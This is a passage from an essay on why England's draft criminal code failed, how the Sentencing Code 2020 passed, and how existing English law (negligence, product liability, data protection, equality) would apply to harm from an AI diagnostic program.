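| Computer misuse | 1989 | Computer Misuse Act 1990 |
| Rape within marriage | 1992 | Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 |
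| Offences against the person and general principles | 1993 | A small part enacted in 2004 |
| Year-and-a-day rule in homicide | 1995 | Abolished in 1996 |
| Intoxication | 1995 | Replaced by a report of 2009, which the government rejected |
| Involuntary manslaughter | 1996 | Part enacted in the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 |
| Money transfers | 1996 | Theft (Amendment) Act 1996 |
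| Hearsay evidence | 1997 | Criminal Justice Act 2003 |
| Corruption | 1998 | Replaced by a report of 2008, which led to the Bribery Act 2010 |
| Fraud and deception | 2002 | Part enacted in the Fraud Act 2006 |
| Misuse of trade secrets | None | No legislation from the project |

Nine of the eleven projects led to at least some legislation, which is a respectable record for law reform. The quickest successes were narrow. The Act on money transfers, for example, passed within months of the report because a House of Lords decision that summer had made it hard to convict people of mortgage fraud. Brooke came to think that basic reform of the criminal law rarely passed without such a crisis.

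The approach failed to produce a code, and the Acts remained separate. Parliament left the largest part almost untouched, though it contained the definitions and general principles on which the others were meant to rest. Without that part, each new Act had to rely on its own definitions or the common law.

### Bingham's plea and the promise of 2002

In 1998 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Bingham, asked the government for a criminal code in a speech at the Mansion House in London (*Lord Thomas*, Solicitors Journal, 2016). He published the speech as "A Criminal Code: Must We Wait for Ever?". He wanted a "clear, authoritative, comprehensive, accessible, modern, written statement" of the criminal law, a phrase that a successor quoted in Legal Futures' *Lord Chief Justice calls for codification of criminal law*. Because he was the most senior judge in England and Wales, his support weakened the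 old objection that judges would resent losing their power over the common law.

The government seemed to support codification. In 2001 it promised a core criminal code, and later that year Lord Justice Auld, whom ministers had asked to review the criminal courts, also recommended codification. On 17 July 2002 the Home Secretary, David Blunkett, presented a White Paper, *Justice for All*, that repeated the intention to codify. His opening statement (Hansard 2002) did not mention a code, although it covered retrials after acquittal, magistrates' sentencing powers, previous convictions, new kinds of custodial sentence and £600 million for information technology.

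Oliver Letwin, speaking for the Conservatives, raised the subject of codification. He counted twelve Criminal Justice Bills since 1997 and said that all parties in the House supported codification. Edward Garnier, another Conservative, argued that a codified law would have made many of the twelve unnecessary. Blunkett replied that "codification over time is a valuable objective". The parties' agreement committed nobody to act, because it came without a timetable or a bill. Most of what the White Paper did promise became the Criminal Justice Act 2003.

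A separate attempt to codify criminal procedure went no further. In 2005 and 2006 members of the Cambridge law faculty worked with a sub-committee of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee to turn the Acts on procedure into one code. They held an international conference to learn how other countries had done it. Cambridge Law Faculty's *The Criminal Justice Act 2003* (2009), a note introducing some of the surviving work, says a decision from above ended the project and expresses the hope that the end was only temporary.

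### The Commission's reasons in 2008

The Tenth Programme, dated 10 June 2008, deals with the code in five short paragraphs. The Law Commission said that, after forty-two years of trying to codify the law, it had asked whether projects aimed mainly at codification were realistic and whether it should spend effort and money on them. It gave its reasons for thinking the task had become "ever more difficult".

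The Law Commission cited several obstacles to codification, including the common law, which it described as no less complex in 2007 than in 1965. It also mentioned the influence of European law and the pace of legislation, which added new layers to old ones "with bewildering speed". It concluded that its main priority should be to reform each area of law enough to be able to codify it later, though it would do both at once where it could. The "first direct effect" was to replace the criminal code in its programme with a project to simplify the criminal law.

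Much of this was old policy. Gardiner had wanted reform before codification in 1964, and the Commission had been reforming the criminal law area by area since about 1990. But the code was no longer the stated purpose of the work. Under the new approach, reform was a condition of codifying, but nobody had to decide when the condition was met. An area might also never be ready if new legislation arrived faster than the Commission could reform the old, and the Commission's own description of the pace suggests that this was a real danger.

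The Commission did not mention parliamentary time or ministers in its five paragraphs, although its chairman, Terence Etherton, had focused on them a few months earlier. In *Law Reform in England and Wales*, the text of two lectures from November 2007, Etherton (2008) described the early codification projects as too large, too slow and too remote from the political concerns of the moment. He had dealt with four junior ministers in his fifteen months as chairman. A normal project with a draft bill took about three years, so the minister who had welcomed it had usually left the post by the end. By 2007 the Commission considered a project unsuitable if it had no support from a government department or would take substantially longer than three years, and the time limit alone would have ruled out a criminal code.

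Governments implemented a generally declining share of the Commission's reports, according to Etherton's figures. They implemented twenty-two of the twenty-four law reform reports from its first five years in full and the other two in part. By late 2007 they had implemented 47 per cent of the seventeen published between 1996 and 2000, and 35 per cent of the twenty published from 2001 to 2005. Recent reports had had less time to be implemented, but Etherton also found that many had received no answer. A committee of ministers set up in 2000 to promote the Commission's work had gone about eighteen months without meeting, and a meeting in 2007 failed because only three ministers came.

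Ministers tried to create a faster route in a 2006 government bill, with a clause that would have let them put the Commission's recommendations into law by order. They dropped the clause after peers complained that Parliament would have no chance to amend the proposals. Francis Bennion had thought that a code could not survive amendment by Parliament.

### How quickly was the criminal law changing?

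Of the Commission's reasons, pace is the easiest to measure, although the government did not try. Asked in 2004 how many criminal offences existed, the Home Office minister Baroness Scotland replied that no one attempted "to keep track of the total number" (Hansard, 2004). In 2006 the *Independent* reported that the Labour government had created 3,023 offences since May 1997, nearly one for every day in office. Chalmers (2014), in *Frenzied Law Making*, could not establish the source of that figure.

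James Chalmers and his colleagues at the University of Glasgow instead read through the Acts and statutory instruments (rules that ministers make under powers in an Act) for selected twelve-month periods. They counted each distinct act or omission that could lead to punishment as a separate offence. Chalmers, Leverick and Shaw (2014), in *Patterns of criminalisation in 1951/52, 1997/98 and 2010/11*, give these results for offences that applied in England:

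| Twelve months | New offences applying in England |
|---|---|
| 1951–52 | 786 |
| 1997–98 | 1,235 |
| 2010–11 | 634 |

Labour's first year thus produced more than a third of the newspaper's nine-year total. But more offences were created in 1951–52 than in 2010–11, which is evidence against the common belief that creating large numbers of offences is a recent development. Each figure covers only one year, so special circumstances can distort it. About half of the 1951–52 offences concerned the sale of goods, many of them under food rationing, and a single rationing order created 57.

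Counts of new offences support the Law Commission's point about European law. Across the United Kingdom, none of the new offences in 1951–52 resulted from European directives, compared with 68 per cent in 1997–98 and 59 per cent in 2010–11. New rules were also replaced quickly, and by 2011 around 60 per cent of the offences created in 1997–98 were no longer in force.

Most of this activity had little to do with the draft code. Statutory instruments created nearly all the new offences of 1997–98 and 86 per cent of those in 2010–11, mostly on farming, food, workplace safety, water supply and sanctions. Only 8 offences in 1997–98 and 23 in 2010–11 belonged to general criminal law, about 1 per cent of the total or less. Few of the new offences applied to the public at large. A code like the one published in 1989 could have left a rule on egg labelling in its own regulations, as the draft did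 with many others.

The pace of change was a stronger objection to codifying sentencing, evidence and procedure. Brooke told the chief constables that the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 repealed sections of 48 other Acts, and that he could no longer safely use his own copy of a 1991 Act. In *Chambers* (2008), the Court of Appeal learned shortly before disposing of the appeal that the prosecution had relied on regulations that had been replaced seven years earlier. Two legal databases, including one that prosecutors used, had missed the change.

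The Commission later illustrated the growth of the criminal law with *Halsbury's Statutes*, a multi-volume collection of Acts in force. Its criminal volumes had 1,382 pages covering 1351 to 1988 and 3,746 pages covering the next nineteen years. Chalmers objects that these volumes mainly contain procedure, and that recent Acts will always take up more room in a collection that leaves out repealed ones. The law on theft, violence and complicity, which the code was meant to state, had changed much more slowly.

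### After 2008

The simplification project started with old offences that might no longer serve a purpose. The Commission's examples were treason, public nuisance and kidnapping for ransom. Oddly, it suggested adding a new offence for ransom cases while keeping all the existing ones for other uses. It also promised to seek ministers' agreement before starting each area, to avoid working on subjects the government did not want. Only the 2015 report on public nuisance and outraging public decency has an entry in the implementation table that records legislation. Parliament implemented part of it in 2022 by replacing the common law offence of public nuisance with a statutory one.

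Other criminal law reports from the same period have had mixed results. The government accepted a 2009 report on conspiracy and attempts but decided not to implement it, so the law did not change on two of the three offences that Smith had wanted to bring under one rule. A 2007 report on complicity is still pending.

Ian Dennis had pronounced the code dead in a 2009 editorial, but Jarvis was more hopeful in 2015. He thought the answer to Bingham's question about waiting for ever was now an optimistic "no", partly because politicians of different parties supported the Commission's new work on a sentencing code. In July 2016 another Lord Chief Justice, Lord Thomas, repeated Bingham's appeal at the same annual dinner and suggested the criminal code as the centrepiece of the Commission's next programme, but the Commission did not include it.

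### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Before 1989, the state of the old law and the policy choices involved in tidying it slowed the drafting and forced the team to go beyond restatement. By 1989, though, the Commission had a complete bill in which those choices had been made. The remaining disputes could have given a government reasons to amend particular clauses. In their 1989 answers, ministers referred to controversy in general terms but named no clause that they could not accept. Policy disagreement stopped some later proposals, including the report on intoxication, but there is little sign that it stopped the whole code.

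Legislative time was short, but mainly because ministers preferred to spend it on other things. Etherton reports that the yearly output of legislation rose from 7,567 pages in 1965 to about 20,800 in 2005. Yet governments found time for criminal law whenever they wanted to change it, as Letwin's twelve bills show. They also found time for the Law Commission's work in other fields. In October 1995, while the bill on violence lay untouched, Brooke expected fourteen of the Commission's reports, mostly on civil law, to have become law within fourteen months.

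Parliamentary time was a separate obstacle in one respect. MPs add their own proposals to any criminal justice bill, such as new clauses about the latest crime in the news, so a code of several hundred clauses could have taken far longer to pass than its contents warranted. A civil law bill on, say, the sale of goods in bulk does not attract such additions. Only a minister who cared about the code, rather than merely approving of it, had a reason to risk that delay.

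The speed of legal change is a weaker explanation. Rapid change would have made a code hard to maintain, especially one that covered sentencing or procedure. But after 1989 the Commission tried hardest to reform the law of violence, whose main statute had hardly changed since 1861. If rapid change had been the chief obstacle, a bill on violence should have passed first.

Low ministerial priority therefore explains the most, and the best evidence is what happened when the Commission removed some of the other difficulties. Its 2015 report on offences against the person covered one subject and did not depend on a code. The Justice Committee's *The Work of the Law Commission* (2016) records David Bean, then the Commission's chairman, telling MPs in March 2016 that one proposal alone might save the Treasury £17 million a year, several times what the Commission cost to run.

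Even this proposal carried some political risk. The saving depended on a new offence of aggravated assault, with a maximum sentence of twelve months, that only magistrates could try. Some defendants who could have chosen a jury under section 47 would lose that choice, and a minister might well hesitate to defend the change in Parliament. The government could have avoided this objection by enacting the rest of the report without the new offence, but more than ten years later it had not done so.

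## Why did other codes pass?

If the draft code failed mainly because ministers never made it a priority, codes should pass where a government wants one, even if the old law is tangled or changing fast. Sentencing is a hard test of this idea because Parliament had changed sentencing law more often than almost any other part of criminal justice. Yet Parliament enacted a Sentencing Code in October 2020, twelve years after the Law Commission dropped the criminal code.

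### What judges had to work with

In 2015 the Law Commission gathered all the sentencing legislation then in force, which filled more than 1,300 pages. According to the Commission's *The Sentencing Code* (2018), the sources ranged from the Justices of the Peace Act 1361 to the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. The Commission's press announcement, *New Sentencing Code to help prevent unlawful sentences being handed out*, puts the number of Acts at more than 65.

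The trouble came from how Parliament changed the rules as well as from the number of Acts. *Time for a Code* (O'Sullivan and Ormerod, 2017) explains that a new rule normally applied only to offences committed after it came into force, and the Act that repealed the old rule kept it in force for earlier offences. (Ormerod was the Law Commissioner in charge of the project, and O'Sullivan had been a research assistant at the Commission.) If Parliament replaced one type of community order with another in 2005, a judge sentencing someone in 2015 for an offence committed in 2003 still had to find and use the old order. After decades of this, dozens of sets of rules were in force side by side, and judges in cases of sexual abuse from long ago sometimes had to apply legislation from the 1960s.

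Judges often passed sentences that the law did not allow. Robert Banks, who edits a handbook on sentencing, examined 262 appeals against sentence from 2012 and found unlawful sentences in 95 of them, or 36 per cent. This does not mean that a third of all sentences were unlawful, since people who appeal are not typical of the million or more whom the courts sentence each year, but the figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or that judges corrected themselves. David Bean, the Commission's chairman, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee for its *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2018) that the defence would typically argue that five years was too long, and the court's own staff would then point out that the sentence was unlawful.

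### How the Sentencing Code became law

When the Commission was choosing projects for the programme it published in 2011, Lord Justice Leveson, then head of the Sentencing Council, proposed that it simplify and codify the whole law of sentencing. Judges and academics supported him, but the Lord Chancellor would not back the project at that time. In 2014, with the law no simpler, the coalition government agreed to a project on sentencing procedure, and work began in January 2015.

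The Commission's first big task was to establish what the law was. In October 2015 it published a 1,300-page compilation, the first to set out all of this legislation by subject, and gave judges and lawyers six months to point out errors.

The project covered only procedure, the steps by which a court arrives at a sentence. Its terms of reference excluded the penalties for particular offences, except where a coherent code had to deal with them. The Commission had hoped to include judge-made rules on sentencing and some policy reforms. After the Brexit referendum of 2016 and the election of 2017, Parliament had little time left for large bills that needed long debates, so the Commission dropped both plans. Instead it drafted the Code as a consolidation bill, which could restate legislation but hardly change it.

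Restating every old layer would have preserved the worst of the problem, so the Commission proposed what it called a "clean sweep". Anyone convicted after the Code came into force would be sentenced under it, regardless of when they committed the offence. In the example above, the judge would no longer need the old community order. The exceptions ensure that nobody receives a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time of the offence, or a minimum sentence that did not then exist.

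The clean sweep did change the law, so it could not go into a consolidation bill. The Commission needed a short preparatory Act to make that change and correct small errors in the existing statutes. A government normally adds such clauses to a larger bill on a related subject, but Bean told the Lords committee in June 2018 that no criminal justice bill was available that year. Ministers eventually introduced a separate bill through a procedure that the House of Lords has used since 2008 for uncontroversial Law Commission bills. A committee of about twelve peers hears evidence and goes through the clauses, which saves time in the main chamber.

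That bill was lost when Parliament dissolved for the 2019 election. The Ministry of Justice's *Sentencing (Pre-consolidation Amendments) Act 2020 Explanatory Notes* (2020) record that the government reintroduced the bill in the new Parliament with the amendments it had already tabled. The preparatory Act received Royal Assent on 8 June 2020.

The Code was a 416-clause bill when the Commission published it, but it took very little of Parliament's time. A consolidation bill starts in the Lords, and a joint committee of both Houses checks that it makes no real change to the law. The Commons does not debate the bill at second reading and often completes every stage in one day. The justification is that Parliament has already debated the rules. The bill became law on 22 October 2020, and the Code took effect on 1 December.

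Even so, it had to overcome some suspicion. Bean told the committee that Lord Adonis, a Labour peer, had argued against consolidating the law because it might send more people to prison, and reformers ought to be trying to send fewer. Bean replied that the Code would not affect the prison population either way, which he could say only because the project left penalties unchanged.

The expected savings also helped. The *Sentencing Code Impact Assessment*, which accompanied the 2018 report, estimated a benefit of £256 million over ten years, within a range of £182 million to £337 million. About three quarters of the annual figure came from shorter sentencing hearings, most of them in magistrates' courts. The estimate therefore depended largely on how much faster judges and magistrates would find the law.

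### Is it really a code, and has it lasted?

The Sentencing Code is a consolidation in form. It does not contain the whole law of sentencing, because it leaves out judge-made rules and sentencing guidelines. It resembles a code in that Parliament is supposed to make later changes by amending its text. The Law Commission's 2023 book on its own methods quotes a description of codes as "a means of preventing consolidations from disintegrating".

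The worry about disintegration was well founded. Parliament had consolidated sentencing law in 2000, and only three years later the Criminal Justice Act 2003 replaced large parts of that consolidated law. The Commission therefore recommended in 2018 that all later changes go into the Code, and that the text of each amended section show which cases the change covers.

So far Parliament has largely done this. The Sentencing Act 2026, passed on 22 January 2026, adds to the Code a new chapter on income reduction orders and new sections requiring courts to suspend most prison sentences of twelve months or less. It also raises the longest sentence a court can suspend from two years to three. The changes to suspended sentences took effect in March 2026, according to the Howard League's *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026 and when*.

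The two-year limit still applies to anyone convicted before the change, so the Code again contains both old and new rules. The problem is milder than before because both rules are in the same section and the choice between them depends on the date of conviction, not the date of the offence. Most people are sentenced soon after conviction, so the old limit will apply in fewer and fewer cases, whereas a rule tied to the date of the offence can apply for decades.

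Even with amendments, the law is not all in one place. The rules on release from prison remain mostly in the 2003 Act, and a large part of the 2026 Act concerns release and recall.

The survival of the Sentencing Code weakens one explanation for the failure of the 1989 draft criminal code. The Law Commission had cited the pace of legislation as a reason for giving up the criminal code, and this objection was strongest for sentencing and procedure. Yet Parliament codified sentencing after at least fourteen major Acts had changed it since 1991. Constant change made a code harder to produce but also more useful, because judges and lawyers could see the problems of working without one.

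### The decline of consolidation

The Sentencing Code is unusual even among consolidations. The Law Commission produced 220 consolidation Acts between 1965 and 2006, more than five a year on average. By 2023 it had produced only three more, on charities (2011), co-operative societies (2014) and sentencing (2020).

In 1982 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Hailsham, reported ten consolidation Acts in one parliamentary session and twelve in the next (Hansard (1982)). He said the pace was limited by too few drafters, current legislation that kept changing the law, and a lack of resources in government departments, but he did not list a shortage of debating time.

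Thirty years later Lloyd Jones (2013), a former academic lawyer who chaired the Commission, gave a similar explanation in *The Law Commission and the Implementation of Law Reform*. He argued that the need for consolidation had grown with the volume of legislation, but that it was difficult to keep departments interested. In 2006 the Department for Work and Pensions asked the Commission to consolidate the law on private pensions. The department withdrew its support in October 2010, when the draft had reached 848 clauses and the Commission was less than five months from publishing it for consultation. The Commission could not finish the work alone and abandoned it. In 2011 it announced that it would stop seeking out such projects and would want a firmer commitment from the department concerned before starting one.

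Another of his reasons was that a large consolidation can take two or three years, and each new Act on the subject makes it more complicated. Online databases also now show statutes as amended, which removes one reason for re-enacting them, though they do not help when the rules are scattered across many Acts. As a Supreme Court judge, Lloyd-Jones (2018) added in *Codification of Welsh Law* that there was usually little point in starting unless the law was likely to stay stable until the project was finished. The Commission consolidated sentencing law even though it did not meet that condition.

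These figures matter for the criminal code because consolidation bills need almost no debating time. If the parliamentary timetable had been the main obstacle to tidying the law, consolidation should have continued at its old rate. Instead, it fell to almost nothing because departments would not spare lawyers and money for work that won ministers no credit.

Wales is a useful comparison because the same Commission works there with a different government. In its 2016 report on Welsh law, the Commission recommended organising legislation on devolved subjects into codes. The Welsh Government agreed, and the Legislation (Wales) Act 2019 now requires it to publish programmes for making the law more accessible. The Welsh parliament, the Senedd, created a procedure for consolidation bills and first used it for an Act on the historic environment in 2023. Welsh ministers also borrowed one of the Commission's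 lawyers for several years to help draft a planning code. The Law Commission's *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) records that this code became the Planning (Wales) Act 2026.

### Codes for India, and a failure at Westminster

A consolidation can avoid questions of policy. Victorian codifiers of the criminal law could not, and their record shows what else a code needs.

In 1828 Henry Brougham, a barrister and MP, called for codification in a Commons speech that lasted more than six hours. As Lord Chancellor, he set up a royal commission in 1833. Another commission worked on the criminal law from 1845 to 1849, but Parliament passed no code.

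The British government of India enacted a criminal code, which Parliament had not managed to do for England and Wales. The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay led the commission that drafted it in 1837. He wrote new definitions instead of restating the mixture of English, Islamic and local rules that courts in India then applied. He also added short worked examples, a device that Smith's team used again in 1985. British judges in India criticised the draft, and officials left it alone for years. The Indian Penal Code became law in 1860, after the rebellion of 1857 and the transfer of power from the East India Company to the Crown. It remained India's main criminal statute until July 2024.

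The Indian code covered most serious crime and contained a great deal of new policy, so it did not pass because it was narrow or because it restated existing law. The council that enacted it consisted entirely of unelected British officials and judges, so no member had to defend the definition of murder to voters, and the government controlled the timetable. The code still took twenty-three years, which suggests that removing parliamentary opposition does little good until a government decides to act.

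James Fitzjames Stephen saw the Indian codes at first hand as legal member of the governor-general's council from 1869 to 1872. Back in England he drafted a code of indictable offences, the more serious crimes that went to a jury. The government introduced it in the Commons in May 1878, then withdrew it so that a royal commission that included Stephen could revise it. A new bill followed in April 1879. The Lord Chief Justice, Alexander Cockburn, favoured codification but criticised the bill at length, partly because it left so much law outside. The bill came back in 1880 and was before a select committee when Disraeli called an election that March. It lapsed when Parliament was dissolved.

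Unlike the 1989 draft, this bill had government backing, but ministers did not press it hard enough for it to pass. It lapsed when Parliament was dissolved, Disraeli lost the election, and his successors never passed the code. The preparatory bill for the Sentencing Code also lapsed at a dissolution, in 2019, but it became law within seven months because the returning government reintroduced it.

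### Canada's success and New Zealand's failure

In 1892 Canada enacted a code based on Stephen's draft. John Thompson, the minister of justice, sponsored the bill, which also drew on a digest of Canadian law by the judge George Burbidge. Thompson had a motive that English ministers lacked, because a code would help to unify the country's criminal law. The federal Parliament had been responsible for criminal law since 1867, but the provinces had brought different rules with them when they joined.

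The Canadian code was broad and went through an ordinary elected legislature, so it is the best evidence that a full criminal code could pass in a common law country. But Thompson's code left common law offences in force, and Parliament abolished them, except for contempt of court, only in a revision that took effect in 1955. Thompson could also point to a draft that senior English judges had already revised, which spared him many of the arguments about individual rules.

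Passing a code did not keep Canada's criminal law up to date or well organised. Offences such as fraudulent witchcraft stayed in the code until 2018, and attempts to replace the code with a modern one have failed. Pamela Ferguson, in *Constructing A Criminal Code*, finds the code's arrangement haphazard. One section contains a rule that a postage stamp counts as property, a rule on proving that a document was delivered, and part of the definition of sexual intercourse.

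New Zealand also adopted a code modelled on Stephen's, in 1893, and later replaced it with the Crimes Act 1961. In 1989 its government introduced a bill to replace that Act. The bill failed, even though it had a sponsor and the country was used to having a code. The proposal to merge murder with manslaughter contributed to the failure and, according to Ferguson, so did poor salesmanship. She sees a similar pattern in the United States, where a draft federal code of the early 1970s that would have banned handguns and legalised consensual sodomy never passed. One or two unpopular proposals could defeat a whole code, including hundreds of clauses that few people would have opposed.

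Ferguson warns, however, that a code that promises only to make life easier for lawyers will not interest the public or politicians. The Sentencing Code came close to that description, but its supporters could point to a large saving and a startling rate of error in sentencing under the existing law.

### What the successful codes had in common

The table sets these codes beside the English draft of 1989.

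| Code | Scope | New policy | Government sponsor | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Penal Code | Most serious crime | A great deal | Yes | Appointed council | Passed in 1860 |
| Stephen's English bill | Indictable offences | Some | Yes, but not a determined one | Ordinary bill | Lost in 1880 |
| Canadian Criminal Code | Most crime, and procedure | Some | Yes | Ordinary bill | Passed in 1892 |
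| English draft code | Main crimes and general principles | Some | No | Never introduced | Project dropped in 2008 |
| New Zealand Crimes Bill | Main crimes and general principles | A good deal | Yes | Ordinary bill | Failed after 1989 |
| Sentencing Code | Sentencing procedure | Almost none | Yes | Consolidation bill | Passed in 2020 |

Every code that passed had a government that wanted it, which supports the view that low priority did the most damage to the English draft. But Stephen's bill and the New Zealand bill show that a sponsor was not enough. Some successful codes also had an advantage that weakened opposition or made it easier to get round. In India the government faced no elected members, and in Britain the Sentencing Code raised no new questions of punishment. Canada had neither advantage, but a determined minister, a ready draft and a willingness to leave the common law in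 place seem to have been sufficient.

Six codes from very different countries and centuries cannot show how much each condition mattered. The Sentencing Code in particular is weak evidence of whether Parliament would have accepted the 1989 draft. It passed so easily because the Commission had removed whatever needed debate, including matters it had originally wanted to cover. A criminal code could not have avoided policy choices this way, since it had to define recklessness and decide when a person may use force against an attacker.

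The Lords procedure for uncontroversial bills would not have been an obvious alternative either. It generally requires the leaders of all the main parties in the House to support a bill in principle. By March 2026 twelve Law Commission bills on subjects such as insurance, trusts, arbitration and digital assets had become law this way. Only one, the short Act that prepared the way for the Sentencing Code, concerned criminal law.

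## What existing law would a comprehensive British AI statute have to deal with?

Unlike the team that drafted the criminal code, which knew which rules it meant to replace, a team drafting a comprehensive AI statute for Britain would first have to work out which rules already applied, because few of them mention AI. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) discusses much of this law without proposing any reforms. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out how private law deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under the Master of the Rolls, the senior civil judge.

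Some existing rules, including negligence, contract and product liability, let an injured person claim compensation. Others, such as the rules on medical devices and financial services, set standards for companies to meet before anything goes wrong, and a regulator enforces them. Data protection and equality law do some of both.

### A misread scan

Suppose an NHS hospital uses a program to check chest scans for tumours. The program marks one patient's scan as clear. A radiologist looks at the scan briefly, agrees and sends the patient home. Nine months later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the first scan, and the patient loses a lung that an earlier operation would have saved. The program might have been built into a new scanner, or the hospital might have subscribed to it and run it over the internet.

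| Rules | Who might be liable | What the patient must prove | Does it matter how the program arrived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The hospital, perhaps the software company | A duty of care, carelessness, and injury resulting from it | Not in principle |
| Contract and consumer rights | A private hospital, but not an NHS one | Breach of the contract | Rarely |
| Consumer Protection Act 1987 | The scanner's manufacturer | A defect, and injury resulting from it | Yes, a great deal |
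| Data protection | The hospital, perhaps the software company | A breach of the data rules, and harm resulting from it | No |
| Equality Act 2010 | The hospital | That using the program puts the patient and others of the same sex, race or other protected group at a disadvantage | No |
| Medical device rules | The manufacturer, to the regulator | Nothing, because the regulator acts | Both versions count as devices |

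### Who was careless?

The simplest claim is against the hospital, which is responsible for its employees' carelessness. Under the test in *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's note on clinical claims, says this test still applies when doctors use AI. NHS trusts also have a duty to patients that they cannot hand over to a contractor, so the hospital would still be liable if it had sent the scan to an outside company whose staff read it carelessly. It is less clear how this duty applies when the program got it wrong and nobody at the company was careless.

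The way responsible doctors use such programs is still changing. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a summary by a society of technology lawyers, the Taskforce concluded that a professional could be negligent for using an unsuitable tool, failing to check its results, or not using AI when a competent colleague would have done so. The Law Commission considers a program that diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy, and asks when a doctor may reasonably decide otherwise, given that some programs outperform people at some diagnostic tests. A doctor could face a claim for wrongly overruling the program or for wrongly following it.

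If the tumour was faint enough for a careful radiologist to miss, the hospital was probably not negligent, and the patient would have to find a defendant further up the supply chain. In the Law Commission's version of the example, one company develops a general-purpose AI model, known as a foundation model, and another adapts it. A third prepares the training data, and a fourth may write the surrounding software.

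Courts have dealt with supply chains like this since 1932, when the House of Lords held in *Donoghue v Stevenson* that a manufacturer of ginger beer could owe a duty of care to a woman who said she had found a snail in her bottle. It is unclear how far the principle extends to the companies behind an AI system. The company that prepared the data has no contact with patients, yet it may have had more influence on the error than the hospital.

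The Taskforce thought that developers of narrow programs for a particular task would often owe a duty of care. It thought foundation model developers would generally be less exposed to liability if the harm came from a use they could not foresee or that someone else had failed to test. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* highlights the finding that a developer's software updates could help show that it had taken on a duty of care.

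### Proving what went wrong

A claimant in negligence must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury, usually by showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. The Law Commission explains that modern AI systems make this difficult. They are hard to predict because they are autonomous, meaning that they pursue a goal with little human control, and adaptive, meaning that their outputs change as they learn. They are also opaque, because developers keep many technical details secret and even experts who have all the details often cannot explain why a system produced a particular result.

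Opacity affects some claims more than others. The patient can succeed against the hospital by showing that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour, without explaining how the program works. A claim against the developer is much harder, because the patient has to identify a careless step in the design, training or testing and show that the program would otherwise have found the tumour. That takes an expensive expert and access to material that the company will probably call a trade secret.

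Patients can fail at this stage even when no AI is involved. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment cut his chance of surviving free of cancer for ten years from 42 per cent to 25 per cent. The House of Lords refused him damages by three to two because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Courts sometimes relax the usual test if the carelessness made a material contribution to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expanded its analysis of this in the final version of its statement.

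A liability gap arises when an AI system causes harm and no person or company is legally responsible. The Law Commission gives the example of a cleaning robot that injures a baby. The makers had tested it thoroughly, it had never hurt anyone before, and no one can discover why it did this time. Arguing that the injury was unforeseeable would be a weak defence, because a machine that moves around a home could obviously hurt a child, and the law does not require the makers to have foreseen exactly how. They have a better defence if they took every reasonable precaution, because then they were not negligent.

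The Commission points out that such gaps also exist outside AI, because people cause many injuries that nobody has to pay for. Whether a gap needs filling depends on the purpose of liability. In the robot's case, the parents might be able to rely on product liability instead of negligence, because a robot is plainly a product.

### Inside the scanner or on its own

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the producer of a defective product has to pay for the injury it causes, even if no one was careless. If a faulty program built into a scanner injures a patient, the patient can sue the scanner's manufacturer without finding out which company wrote the program. EM Law (2025) explains that a company that puts its own brand on a product also counts as its producer.

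The patient still has to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. No scanner finds every tumour, so one mistake is probably not enough. A court might compare the program with an average radiologist, a very good one or rival programs, and there is little case law on which comparison is right. Producers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they supplied the product. The right to claim ends ten years after supply, and it is unclear how that applies to an eleven-year-old scanner that received new software last month.

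If the hospital subscribed to the program separately, this claim probably disappears. The Act covers "goods", and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that pure software is unlikely to qualify. The patient would then have to prove that someone was careless, even though the program, the mistake and the injury are the same. Similarly, the law that applied to J. C. Smith's man depended on whether he was defending his trousers or his leg.

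*St Albans v ICL* (1996) may offer a third answer. A Court of Appeal judge suggested there, in remarks that did not decide the case, that a program is not goods but a disk containing it is. If a court took the same approach to the 1987 Act, the patient's rights could depend on whether the supplier had provided the software on a disk or as a download.

### Contract, data, equality and the regulators

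Unlike an NHS patient, a private patient has a contract with the hospital, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires the hospital to use reasonable care and skill, which adds little to negligence. The same Act gives more protection to someone who pays for a phone app that checks photographs of moles, because the app is "digital content" and must be of satisfactory quality however careful the seller was. A consumer who buys bad diagnostic software may therefore have an easier claim than a patient whose hospital bought the same software.

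Contracts between the companies affect who finally pays. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier cannot use a contract or notice to escape liability for negligently injuring someone, but it can often limit how much the hospital later recovers from it.

Data protection law applies because a scan is personal data about someone's health. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, the hospital must handle it lawfully, fairly and transparently, and a patient can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach. It is unclear whether a wrong result is legally "inaccurate" data. If it is, patients might be able to bring a misdiagnosis as a data protection claim. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also provides safeguards for people affected by important automated decisions with no meaningful human involvement. Whether the radiologist's brief look was meaningful is close to the question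 of whether it was careful, but the data protection regulator can investigate only whether it was meaningful.

Equality law would matter if the program missed more tumours in women, perhaps because most of its training scans came from men. A woman could then claim indirect discrimination, and the hospital would have to justify using the program. Public bodies must also consider equality in advance. In *Bridges* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police breached this duty by not satisfying itself that its facial recognition software was free of bias. The Law Commission notes that a public body may be unable to check this because suppliers keep their training data confidential.

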